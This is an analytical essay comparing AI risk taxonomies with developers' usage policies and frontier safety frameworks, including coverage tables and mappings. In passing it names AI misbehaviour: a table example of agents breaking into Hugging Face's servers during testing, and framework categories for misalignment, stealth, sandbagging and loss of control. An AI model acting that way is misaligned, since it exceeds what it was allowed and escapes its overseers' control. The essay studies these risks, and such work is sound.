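Policies that shared a heading could still differ widely in what they prohibited. The researchers found 11 kinds of harassment across the documents, including threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company named more than six. Under celebrating suffering, Cohere banned belittling victims, Mistral banned denying events such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu banned glorifying wars of aggression.

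The rare categories are more revealing. The table sets the 2024 counts for some of them beside what Anthropic's policy contains now.

| AIR 2024 category | Sets that named it in 2024, out of 13 | Anthropic's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating Specific Types of Rights, such as intellectual property | 7 | Bans it |
| Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems | 6 | Allows many such uses, with human control and safety limits |
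| Fraudulent Schemes | 2 | Bans fraud, scams and pyramid schemes |
| Offensive Language | 2 | Has no general ban |
| Non-Consensual Nudity | 1 | Bans it, along with tools for producing it |
| Deterring Democratic Participation | 1 | Bans deception and intimidation that keep people from voting |
| Disempowering Workers | 0 | Requires human review of decisions on hiring, pay and discipline |

A low count doesn't always mean that companies ignored the harm. Only DeepSeek and Baidu named fraudulent schemes, for instance, but OpenAI's policies also described fraud-related risks, which the researchers must have coded under another heading. Only Stability AI banned non-consensual nudity, probably because it makes image generators. Zeng and colleagues suggest that companies producing only text had less reason to mention it.

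The most striking finding in 2024 was in the last row, because no company policy mentioned harm to workers. Anthropic's current rules cover part of this category. For example, an employer can't let Claude cut someone's hours without a qualified person's review. But the AIR category also includes harmful disruption to the labour force, and nothing in the policy would stop an employer from replacing a whole department with Claude. One company's policy can't update the counts for the other eight, so the 2024 figures should not be read as a description of the industry today.

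Companies change their policies often enough that the date of a comparison affects its results. OpenAI's January 2024 revision, for example, dropped its bans on depicting violence and on military uses, shortened the section on system security, and added detail on political manipulation and defamation.

DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 per cent of the level-3 categories, with a brief mention counted as half a point. DeepSeek scored highest, partly because it was the only one of the nine developers that offered its services in the EU, the United States and China. A longer list of forbidden uses can make a product worse. DeepSeek's list also included subverting state power, and the researchers describe some of what Chinese regulators demand in this area as censorship.

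### How companies and governments differed

Governments named fewer risks than companies did. EU law and China's regulations each touched on 23 of the 45 level-3 categories. The American executive order of October 2023 touched on either 16 or 20, as Zeng and colleagues give both figures. The EU total includes data protection law and recitals, which explain a law's purpose but aren't binding. The AI Act's mandatory requirements covered only seven categories.

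Governments rarely mentioned risks as specific as self-harm, which companies cover. The American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did mention harm to workers. All three governments were concerned about automated decisions and AI systems that operate unsafely on their own, but fewer than half of the company sets named unsafe autonomous operation. The paper says that all three governments share seven risk categories but lists ten, which is another sign that its smaller counts need care.

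China offered the best test of whether law shapes company policy, because its rules for generative AI were already in force. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered more than 90 per cent of the risks in those rules. The gaps were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated fields such as medicine. Their terms of service made users responsible for the risk of relying on the model's output.

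Some of the wording in Anthropic's current policy also seems to come from the EU AI Act. The Act refers to exploiting people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", and Anthropic bans practices that exploit people on almost exactly those grounds. AIR 2024 found this idea only in the European rules.

Zeng and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that governments could require more without adding to the burden on companies that already ban the uses in question. A company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes and decide how hard to look for violations. If a regulator enforced the same ban, the company would have to pay for records and audits, and pay fines when it failed to comply.

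### Sorting Anthropic's new clauses

A taxonomy is most useful if it can also classify rules written after it was designed. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains several new or expanded clauses that test this. In the table below, a clause fits a category if both the harm and the kind of victim match. The category needs stretching if it covers only part of the clause. The comparison stops at level 3 because readers are more likely to agree on a classification there than at level 4.

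| Clause in Anthropic's policy | Closest AIR 2024 category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or operating software for weapons, including targeting and fire control | Weapons and warfare, under Violence & Extremism | Fits |
| Tracking people or their property without consent | Unauthorized Privacy Violations | Fits in part, and has to be split |
| Letting a model control hardware that could injure someone | Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems | Needs stretching |
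| "Sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" | None | No place |

Weapon software is the easiest to classify. People die or lose their homes whether the policy writer had in mind a rifle or the program that aims it. The categories overlap somewhat, because a gun that picks its own targets is also an autonomous system operating unsafely. A coder can classify the clause by what it mainly forbids, which is building the weapon.

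The tracking clause fits several AIR 2024 categories. Following someone's phone without permission is a privacy violation involving location data, which AIR 2024 covers specifically. But Anthropic's examples of tracking include battlefield management, which belongs with warfare, and predictive policing, which is closer to automated decision-making, since the worst outcome may be that police keep stopping an innocent man because of a score. If an employer does the tracking, the clause also touches on the surveillance of workers. A coder who chooses one category will lose most of this detail, but using all four will make a single sentence look like four separate policies.

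Anthropic sets conditions on hardware uses rather than banning any outright. If a model runs a robot arm that could crush someone, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and the arm must stop or hold a safe position if it loses its connection to Claude. A controller independent of the model must enforce the limits on speed and force. Conditional rules like these can still be matched to AIR 2024 categories, because Zeng and colleagues also coded OpenAI's conditional rule on professional advice.

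The clause is hard to map because it covers insulin pumps, surgical tools, and even a fault in a food factory that poisons customers weeks later. To fit it, the AIR category would have to cover medical errors and defective products as well as runaway machines. The taxonomy has no place for the controls because it classifies risks, not safeguards.

The clause on cruelty toward models doesn't fit any category in AIR 2024. A keyword search would put it under harassment, where the taxonomy lists abuse and insults, but companies wrote their harassment rules to protect people. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models. The clause describes harm to a victim only if models can suffer, and AIR 2024 has no category for that kind of victim.

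Anthropic intends the clause only for extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Hindustan Times quotes the company as saying that ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain acceptable. Anthropic enforces the clause mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, so few people are likely to lose their accounts over it.

### Harms that start with the model

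AIR 2024 fits behaviour specifications less well than usage policies, because the company documents it draws on were rules for customers. Most of its categories cover people misusing AI systems. In the Model Spec, OpenAI now distinguishes three sources of risk: harmful instructions from users or developers, manipulation by third parties, and failures that originate with the model. Usage policies mainly deal with harmful instructions.

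In the example of the email about the restaurant, a model that revealed the pregnancy would violate privacy by disclosing health data, which AIR 2024 has a category for. But the user would have done nothing wrong, so a company that relied on its usage policy would have nobody to warn or ban. It would have to retrain the model or change how its memory works.

Of the Spec's five values, harm minimization matches the taxonomy best. Honesty overlaps with the categories for deception, and human agency with those for manipulation, if the coder ignores who is doing the deceiving or manipulating. Faithfulness to human intent has no obvious counterpart except the category for unsafe autonomous operation, which wouldn't cover an agent that quietly spends more than its user allowed. The taxonomy also has no level-3 category for automated AI research, which most companies with capability thresholds cover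 in their frameworks. The taxonomy includes only risks named in the policies it was built from, and Zeng and colleagues excluded those frameworks, so the gap is not evidence of how seriously companies took the risk.

### What a written ban can't show

Zeng and colleagues warn that their coverage figures don't measure how hard a company works to prevent harm. Mistral's policies didn't specifically ban societal risks and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. But Mistral could in principle have enforced that ban more strictly than a rival enforced a detailed list.

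The gap between what a policy prohibits and what the developer can enforce is widest for open-weight models. People usually run these models on their own computers, so the developer can't see how they are used or close a user's account. Meta's licence for Llama 2 and Llama 3 was more detailed than the terms for its own chatbot, although Meta had far less power to enforce it.

Researchers can test part of this by turning the categories into requests and counting how often a model refuses. AIR 2024 was designed partly to support such evaluations. The results would show how well the training and classifiers work on requests that look harmful. They would show much less about misuse that involves harmless-looking requests, such as when a fraudster asks for a polite payment reminder and changes the bank details himself.

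## The frameworks' risk domains on the MIT AI Risk Repository

Automated AI research has no level-3 category in AIR 2024, but it has a place in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository starts from published classifications of AI risk and sorts harms of every size into 24 subdomains. Together, the nine frameworks with thresholds cover only five of these subdomains. All nine cover the subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks, and at most six cover any other single subdomain.

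### 1,725 risks from 74 documents

People who write about AI risk often use one word for different problems. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens. To create a shared vocabulary, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing classifications of AI risk and sorts the risks they list. The March 2026 version includes 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

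The repository's team began in April 2024 by searching for papers and reports that proposed a classification of AI risks, then followed the citations in both directions. This produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and put the records most likely to be relevant first, so they could stop after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Since then, experts and members of the public have suggested another 122 documents, of which the team accepted 31. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December 2025 batch alone added about 200 risks.

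The team copied each risk in the wording of its source document. Several documents can list the same danger, so the total of 1,725 is a better measure of how much people have written about AI risk than of how many dangers there are. The team also excluded documents about only one kind of risk, one industry or one place, so a thorough study of biased hiring software would not have qualified.

The researchers sorted the entries into an existing classification, changed the categories where the entries didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They did this twice, because some authors classify risks by cause and others by the resulting harm.

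### Sorting by cause

The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks who causes the harm, whether they intend it, and whether it happens before or after deployment. "Intentional" means that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an AI system can cause harm intentionally too. Three cases show how it works:

| Case | Who causes it | Intentional? | When |
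|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a released model to help make a nerve agent | Human | Yes | After deployment |
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | AI | No | After deployment |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | AI | Yes | Before deployment |

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to people. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent. They placed 13 per cent of the risks before deployment and 62 per cent after it.

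The low share for risks before deployment partly reflects when the documents were written. In 2023, few authors worried about what a model might do to another company's servers while its developer tested it. The taxonomy also treats deployment as a single moment, although a developer may use a model internally for months before customers get it. The researchers acknowledge this simplification.

### Sorting by harm

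The domain taxonomy is the one to use for comparing frameworks, since companies also name their risk domains mostly by the harm they fear. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains, listed here with shortened names:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination; 1.2 Toxic content; 1.3 Unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Loss of privacy; 2.2 Security weaknesses in AI systems |
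| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information; 3.2 Loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 Loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 Concentration of power; 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 Devaluation of human effort; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 6.6 Environmental harm |
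| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 Lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 Multi-agent risks |

The numbers follow the paper. The MIT AI Risk Repository's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps 4.2 and 4.3.

Anthropic's clause against cruelty to its models, which had no matching category in AIR 2024, belongs in subdomain 7.5. This is one of the least covered subdomains, mentioned in only 3 per cent of the 74 documents.

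The domains started from *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. They described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaked private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from the way people interact with chatbots, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They also separated risks already observed from those only anticipated. These areas closely resemble the repository's first six domains. Slattery and colleagues had to add the seventh because so many later documents discussed unsafe or misaligned systems.

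*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) reviews 172 pieces of computing research on algorithms in general and sorts the harms into five groups by what happens to people. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from a system and its social setting together. Representational harms include search results that demean a group, allocative harms include lending software that denies loans to members of a group, and quality-of-service harms include a speech recogniser that fails on a group's accent. The other two groups are harms between people, such as stalking, and harms to society as a whole. The repository's subdomain 1.3 closely matches the quality-of-service group, including the extra effort and alienation of users whom a system serves badly.

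### Placing the frameworks

No published mapping covers all the frameworks, so the one below is new, and no second coder has tested it. A company's risk domain counts only if the framework gives it a threshold or requires a response to it. Lists of research topics and promises in other documents, such as usage policies, don't count. Each domain goes into the subdomain that best describes the harm the company wants to prevent, as Slattery and colleagues did with risks that fitted several places. The table uses the latest version of each framework, except that xAI's entry comes from December 2025, when the company still published its thresholds.

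| Developer | Cyberattacks and weapons (4.2) | AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) | Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | Elsewhere | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Automated R&D | None | 3 |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | Safeguards against misaligned models, at High for cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | None | 3 |
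| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyberattacks | Stealth and situational awareness | ML R&D | Harmful manipulation (4.1) | 4 |
| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control | None | Mass fraud (4.3) | 3 |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyberattacks | None | Advanced autonomy | None | 2 |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyberattacks | None | Automated AI R&D | None | 2 |
| xAI (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons | Dishonesty, as a sign of loss of control | None | None | 2 |
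| G42 | Biological threats; cyberattacks | None | None | None | 1 |
| Magic | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | None | AI R&D; autonomous replication | None | 2 |
| Developers reaching it | 9 | 5 | 6 | 1 each | |

No developer covers more than four subdomains, and the average is 2.4. The documents behind the repository cover eight on average and up to 20, but they were written to survey the field, unlike the companies' frameworks. Half of the 22 placements fall in domain 7, which is missing from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy, so a comparison based on that taxonomy would have had no obvious place for loss of control or automated research.

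Some placements could reasonably go the other way:

- Microsoft tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation but has set no thresholds for them. If it does, its total will double to four.
- OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment and lists related abilities, such as sandbagging, for research only. It gets a place in 7.1 because a model that reaches High for cybersecurity must have safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour.
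- All nine developers protect their model weights. The table treats this as a safeguard, because the main danger is what a thief could do with the model. A coder who saw theft as a risk in itself would add 2.2 to every row, and the total would rise from five subdomains to six.

NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver name harms in their frameworks without setting capability thresholds, so the table leaves them out. Counting any named harm would add three subdomains: unlawful discrimination (1.1), named by NVIDIA and Cohere, and child sexual exploitation (1.2) and insecure code (closest to 2.2), both named by Cohere. Even then, 16 of the 24 subdomains would still have no developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that only a minority of frameworks include discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

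### A second opinion on OpenAI

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) mapped OpenAI's framework onto the same 24 subdomains themselves. Saeri also helped to build the repository. The team found that the framework calls on OpenAI to evaluate risks in only three of the 24. For another three, including 7.1, it provides for research or some looser form of attention.

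Coggins and colleagues place OpenAI in three subdomains, as does the table above, and both mappings include 4.2 and 7.2. The third for Coggins and colleagues is governance failure (6.5), because OpenAI worries that self-improving AI could outrun "our current oversight practices", while the table's third is 7.1. Their reading of 6.5 seems too broad, since OpenAI is writing about its own oversight and the subdomain is mainly about regulation that fails to keep up. OpenAI's place in 7.1 is also debatable, since it depends on a threshold for something else.

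The two mappings agree on 22 of 24 subdomains (92 per cent). Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.63, slightly too low even for tentative conclusions, because most of the agreement is on subdomains that both mappings leave empty. Some of the disagreement arises because the mappings follow different rules. The finding that frameworks cover few subdomains is reliable, since no plausible recoding would bring the total close to 24, but the exact number for any one company is much less certain.

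### Where companies draw finer lines

Subdomain 4.2 covers malware, nerve agents, engineered viruses, nuclear bombs, high explosives and lethal autonomous weapons. Companies have good reasons to divide it up. A biologist can't judge whether a model can break into a browser, and a filter that detects questions about pathogens won't detect an exploit. The people who might misuse a model also differ from one kind of weapon to another. Google DeepMind sets separate levels for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones.

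Grouping these risks in one subdomain hides changes that matter. When Anthropic dropped cyber operations and nuclear weapons from its policy in February 2026, it kept thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so its entry in 4.2 would have stayed the same. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, however, would remove the company from 4.1. The two decisions were similar, but a reader who checked only the subdomains would notice only OpenAI's.

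Placing a framework in subdomain 4.2 can also make it look broader than it is. The subdomain's definition includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, but Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework doesn't call for any evaluation of a model's ability to help with either.

A different problem is that subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 overlap. Subdomain 7.2 covers capabilities that could lead to mass harm, and its definition includes weapons development and hacking as well as AI development. Because capability thresholds measure these abilities, a coder who sorted thresholds by what they measure could put every weapons and cyber threshold in 7.2, which would then include all nine developers instead of six. The table sorts thresholds by the harm the company fears, so hacking goes in 4.2 with cyberattacks. Automated research stays in 7.2, the only subdomain whose definition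 includes it.

### Where the taxonomy draws finer lines

The repository, in turn, makes many distinctions that the frameworks do not. It separates models that insult an ethnic group from models that process its members' speech poorly. It has one subdomain for people who trust a chatbot too much and another for people who gradually hand their decisions over to one. None of the nine frameworks in the table has a threshold for any of these risks, or for lost privacy, worse jobs or environmental damage.

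Many of the harms missing from the frameworks are unintentional. For example, someone who builds a biased recruitment tool usually just wants to hire people faster. But nearly all the companies' thresholds concern an attacker who means to do harm or a model that pursues the wrong goal. This can't fully explain the omissions, because most frameworks also leave out mass surveillance and fraud, which are deliberate.

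Other company documents fill some of the gaps. Usage policies ban fraud, stalking and many kinds of discrimination. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied how AI vendors reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and mapped the flaws covered by the vendors' reporting policies onto the repository. Most fell under privacy and security, especially subdomain 2.2. This is less surprising given that the study drew its first sample mainly from security conferences, but it shows that companies address a subdomain missing from the table.

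CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to sort more than 950 governance documents into the same subdomains. The documents covered governance failure, security weaknesses and lack of transparency most. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were covered least, and no company framework in the table has a threshold for any of those three.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on the first-place ranking of "governance failure" because the model didn't understand that category well enough. The model also tended to find coverage that wasn't there, and most of the documents are American. The Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) has since extended the exercise to more than 1,000 documents.

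*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, reaches a similar result. It scores 21 laws, agreements and company policies against a different list of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64 out of 3, and economic and societal risks got almost no coverage. The companies' own rules covered frontier risks best. These are one person's scores, but they suggest that governments have not covered the risks that companies leave out.

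### The companies' case for a narrow scope

Companies don't claim that the missing harms are unimportant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that a framework is a special procedure for risks with four features:

- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model makes things more dangerous than they already are with tools such as search engines.
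- **Severity and scale:** many people could suffer severe harm, or the damage could run to tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** someone can describe a believable path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to undo, so the developer may have no time to react.

OpenAI and Meta use similar tests. The Forum sees a consensus around three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes automated AI research. Each of its six members covers at least two of them. The mapping supports this, since 20 of the 22 placements are in the three matching subdomains.

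The argument is convincing for an engineered virus, because a developer can't wait until someone has used the model to start a pandemic before adding a filter. It is much harder to apply the argument to harms that are individually small and severe only in total.

If 200 million people asked a chatbot about their health in a year, and 1 in 100,000 of them died because of a wrong answer, 2,000 people would die. The Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. The wrong answers would cause twice that many deaths, but they would be spread over the year, so no single day would look catastrophic.

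The example passes the tests of severity and credibility. Marginal risk is harder to judge, because people also found bad advice with search engines, and the chatbot may prevent more deaths than it causes. Velocity is the main reason a framework would leave it out. The deaths come one at a time, so a developer that noticed the first 50 could correct the model and prevent most of the rest.

This is a sound reason for using a different procedure. Holding back a model makes sense when even one failure would be unacceptable. For wrong medical answers, it makes more sense to count the errors, fix them and count again. But this reasoning only holds if someone is counting, because a slow harm that nobody measures can do as much damage as a fast one.

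The irreversibility criterion also excludes less than it seems to. The Forum's wording is "instantaneous or potentially irreversible", so a slow harm could qualify if nobody could undo it. If the public gradually stopped agreeing on basic facts (3.2), that agreement might be very hard to restore. Carbon dioxide from data centres stays in the air for centuries, although each developer's share of the warming is small.

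Coggins and colleagues argue that a harm doesn't have to be measurable, new or sudden to be severe, and that OpenAI should improve its tests for which harms its framework covers. They are right about severity, but adding every severe harm would not help much unless OpenAI also had a sensible response to each one. For example, a developer can't set a capability threshold for discrimination, because a more capable model may well be less biased.

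Job losses would suit a threshold much better. Anthropic once had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it could write a similar one for accountants. The difficulty would be choosing a safeguard once a model reached it. A filter can block instructions for making a nerve agent, but an accountant's work is what the customer is paying the model to do. No safeguard in the frameworks would reduce the job losses without removing the product's main use.

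The Forum also argues that governments everywhere recognise the risks in the frameworks, whereas views of other harms may vary by culture. This argument is weaker because most countries ban child sexual abuse material, yet METR found that only Cohere's framework includes it as a risk.

### Do developers measure what they leave out?

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of the counting that slow harms require. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how much detail each gave about seven subjects. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

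Six of the seven subjects correspond at least roughly to subdomains that are missing from the table of frameworks. The seventh is the financial cost of a model. These are the average scores of five developers with frameworks:

| Developer | Bias (1.1) | Sensitive content (1.2) | Unequal performance (1.3) | Privacy (2.1) | Environment (6.6) | Data workers (part of 6.2) | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
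| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Developers report on some harms for which they have no threshold. Google scores higher on bias than Cohere, although Cohere's framework names discrimination and Google's doesn't. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and the identification of people in photographs.

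The scores for privacy, the environment and data workers are mostly very low. Only 8 per cent of the developers' 186 reports, or about 15, discussed the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues left effects on society as a whole, such as how many jobs AI replaces, out of their study.

Reporting on the environment has also declined. The average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and stayed below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. The trend in reporting on bias is less clear. Reuel and colleagues describe a decline, and Meta, for example, went from strong reporting on its early models to vague mentions on its latest. But the average bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied. That quarter has only 11 models, so the rise may mean little, as may some of the earlier falls.

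Outside evaluations scored an average of 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own, but the way the studies were selected favors the outsiders. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside work on each subject, so they included a paper because it had evaluated something. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and scored it 0 on every subject it didn't mention.

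Ten interviews help explain the gaps. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment was a touchy subject and companies would rather report nothing about it than look bad. Toxic content gets more attention because it can embarrass a company overnight. The first interviewee said developers often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

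Ten people can't represent an industry. The study also measures only what companies publish, so it would miss privacy tests that a developer may run every week but never mention. The researchers finished collecting data in October 2025, a year before Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which included results on child safety, health advice and hallucinations.

Low scores still weaken the case for leaving slow harms to ordinary management, because outsiders can't fully check whether that management is working. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but outsiders can't find out how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers were paid unless the developer tells them.

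## The frameworks' safeguards on the MIT mitigation taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies harms, not the filters, committees and pauses that companies promise in response. Several of its researchers have built a separate taxonomy for those safeguards, with 23 subcategories. On the reading below, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together cover 17 of them, whereas nine frameworks together covered only five of the repository's 24 subdomains of harm. A subcategory counts as covered if any of the three frameworks includes a safeguard of that kind, however weak.

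### 831 measures from 13 documents

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which makes it the same as a safeguard. They did a rapid evidence scan, which is quicker and less thorough than a systematic review. Starting from documents they already knew, they followed references and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. They chose 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 and extracted 831 mitigations.

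To build the categories, the researchers took the measures from four documents and tried grouping them in several ways, such as by who carries out a measure or which risk it addresses. The grouping that fitted the most measures combined when in an AI system's life a measure applies with whether it acts on the technology or on people and organisations. The researchers then adjusted the categories to accommodate the measures that did not fit and tested them on a new document, doing this three times in all. The final categories fitted 815 of the 831 measures.

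The researchers had hoped that AI assistants would do much of this work. But the assistants missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented one, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project. The researchers therefore checked every extraction against the documents, and a person reviewed every classification. Several researchers cross-checked the results, but they don't report how often they agreed.

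| Category | Measures | Subcategories, with the number of measures in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | 1.1 Board structure and oversight (35); 1.2 Risk management (125); 1.3 Conflict of interest protections (8); 1.4 Whistleblower reporting and protection (10); 1.5 Safety decision frameworks (31); 1.6 Environmental impact management (11); 1.7 Societal impact assessment (28) |
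| 2. Technical and security | 101 (12%) | 2.1 Model and infrastructure security (32); 2.2 Model alignment (9); 2.3 Model safety engineering (38); 2.4 Content safety controls (22) |
| 3. Operational process | 295 (36%) | 3.1 Testing and auditing (127); 3.2 Data governance (57); 3.3 Access management (23); 3.4 Staged deployment (8); 3.5 Post-deployment monitoring (50); 3.6 Incident response and recovery (30) |
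| 4. Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | 4.1 System documentation (37); 4.2 Risk disclosure (44); 4.3 Incident reporting (30); 4.4 Governance disclosure (24); 4.5 Third-party system access (19); 4.6 User rights and recourse (19) |

The figures for category 4 contain a small error, since its subcategories add up to 173.

"Testing and auditing" and "risk management" together hold 30 per cent of all the measures, partly because both terms are vague. Risk management includes both a formal method of hazard analysis from engineering and the checks a company makes before it buys a generative AI system. The researchers warn that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risk and believe, or claim, that it was doing risk management.

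Conflict of interest protections, staged deployment, model alignment, whistleblower protection and environmental impact have the fewest measures, with 8 to 11 each. Subjects with few measures can still be important. The MIT team, for example, draws special attention to alignment, which it considers fundamental to preventing catastrophe.

The counts also depend on how finely each document divides up its advice. NIST, the American standards body, supplied 203 measures and the British government 170, together 45 per cent of the total. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 supplied 10. Counting how many documents mention each category avoids this problem and can reverse the order. Data governance has nearly twice as many measures as incident reporting, but only 7 of the 13 documents mention it, while 11 mention incident reporting.

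### What a match with the taxonomy proves

The 13 documents include government guidance, a draft of the EU Code of Practice, academic proposals, surveys of experts and an edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, but no frontier developer's own framework. A match is therefore more informative than one with AIR 2024, which Zeng and colleagues built partly from the companies' own policies. If Anthropic's reporting channel for staff fits a subcategory, for example, people outside Anthropic had also proposed such channels.

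The documents aren't fully independent of the companies, though. The British government's document catalogues practices that frontier developers were already using or considering, and one of the surveys drew on leaders from AI companies, so some of the taxonomy describes what developers already did. A match between a company's framework and the taxonomy can't show that the company followed outside advice or that the advice works.

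### Placing 13 safeguards

Each safeguard below goes in the subcategory whose definition best describes what the safeguard does, even if its name suggests another. The placements are new, and another reader could reasonably classify some of the safeguards differently.

| Safeguard | Source | Subcategory | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person must approve access to model weights | Anthropic's ASL-3 plans | 2.1 Model and infrastructure security | It makes theft harder |
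| Classifiers that block help with biological weapons | Anthropic's framework | 2.3 Model safety engineering | They filter requests and answers so that people can't exploit the model |
| Checks on users' identity | Google DeepMind's framework | 3.3 Access management | They control who can use the model |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | All three frameworks | 3.1 Testing and auditing | The action is an evaluation |
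| Monitoring of a model's chain of thought | Google DeepMind's framework | 3.5 Post-deployment monitoring | It tracks how the model behaves in use |
| Release to trusted users first | Launches of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 3.4 Staged deployment | More people get access in steps |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's framework | 1.1 Board structure and oversight | It makes leaders responsible for reviewing safety |
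| External review of Risk Reports | Anthropic's framework | 3.1 Testing and auditing | Outsiders check the company's assessment |
| Disclosure of lapses in safeguards | Anthropic's framework | 4.3 Incident reporting | It tells outsiders what went wrong |
| Reporting channels for staff | Anthropic's framework | 1.4 Whistleblower reporting and protection | Employees can raise concerns anonymously |
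| Halt to development at the Critical level | OpenAI's framework | 1.5 Safety decision frameworks | A stated result stops the work |
| Safety case for a model that has reached a CCL | Google DeepMind's framework | 1.5 Safety decision frameworks | The release depends on it |
| Publication of test findings with each frontier model | OpenAI's announcement of version 2 | 4.1 System documentation | It records what the tests found |

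The row on releasing first to trusted users is based on two launches, because staged release is easier to find in companies' practice than in their frameworks. The promise to publish test findings comes from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

The rule on disclosing lapses is one of the more useful in the table. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for one stream of conversations for eleven months, which is the kind of lapse this rule should reveal.

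### When a safeguard fits more than one category

Saeri and colleagues count each measure once. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has published a shortened version of the instructions its researchers gave the AI assistants. Each assistant had to name the "best-fit" category, justify the choice, list any secondary categories, and say if no category fitted. A researcher then accepted or changed the answer.

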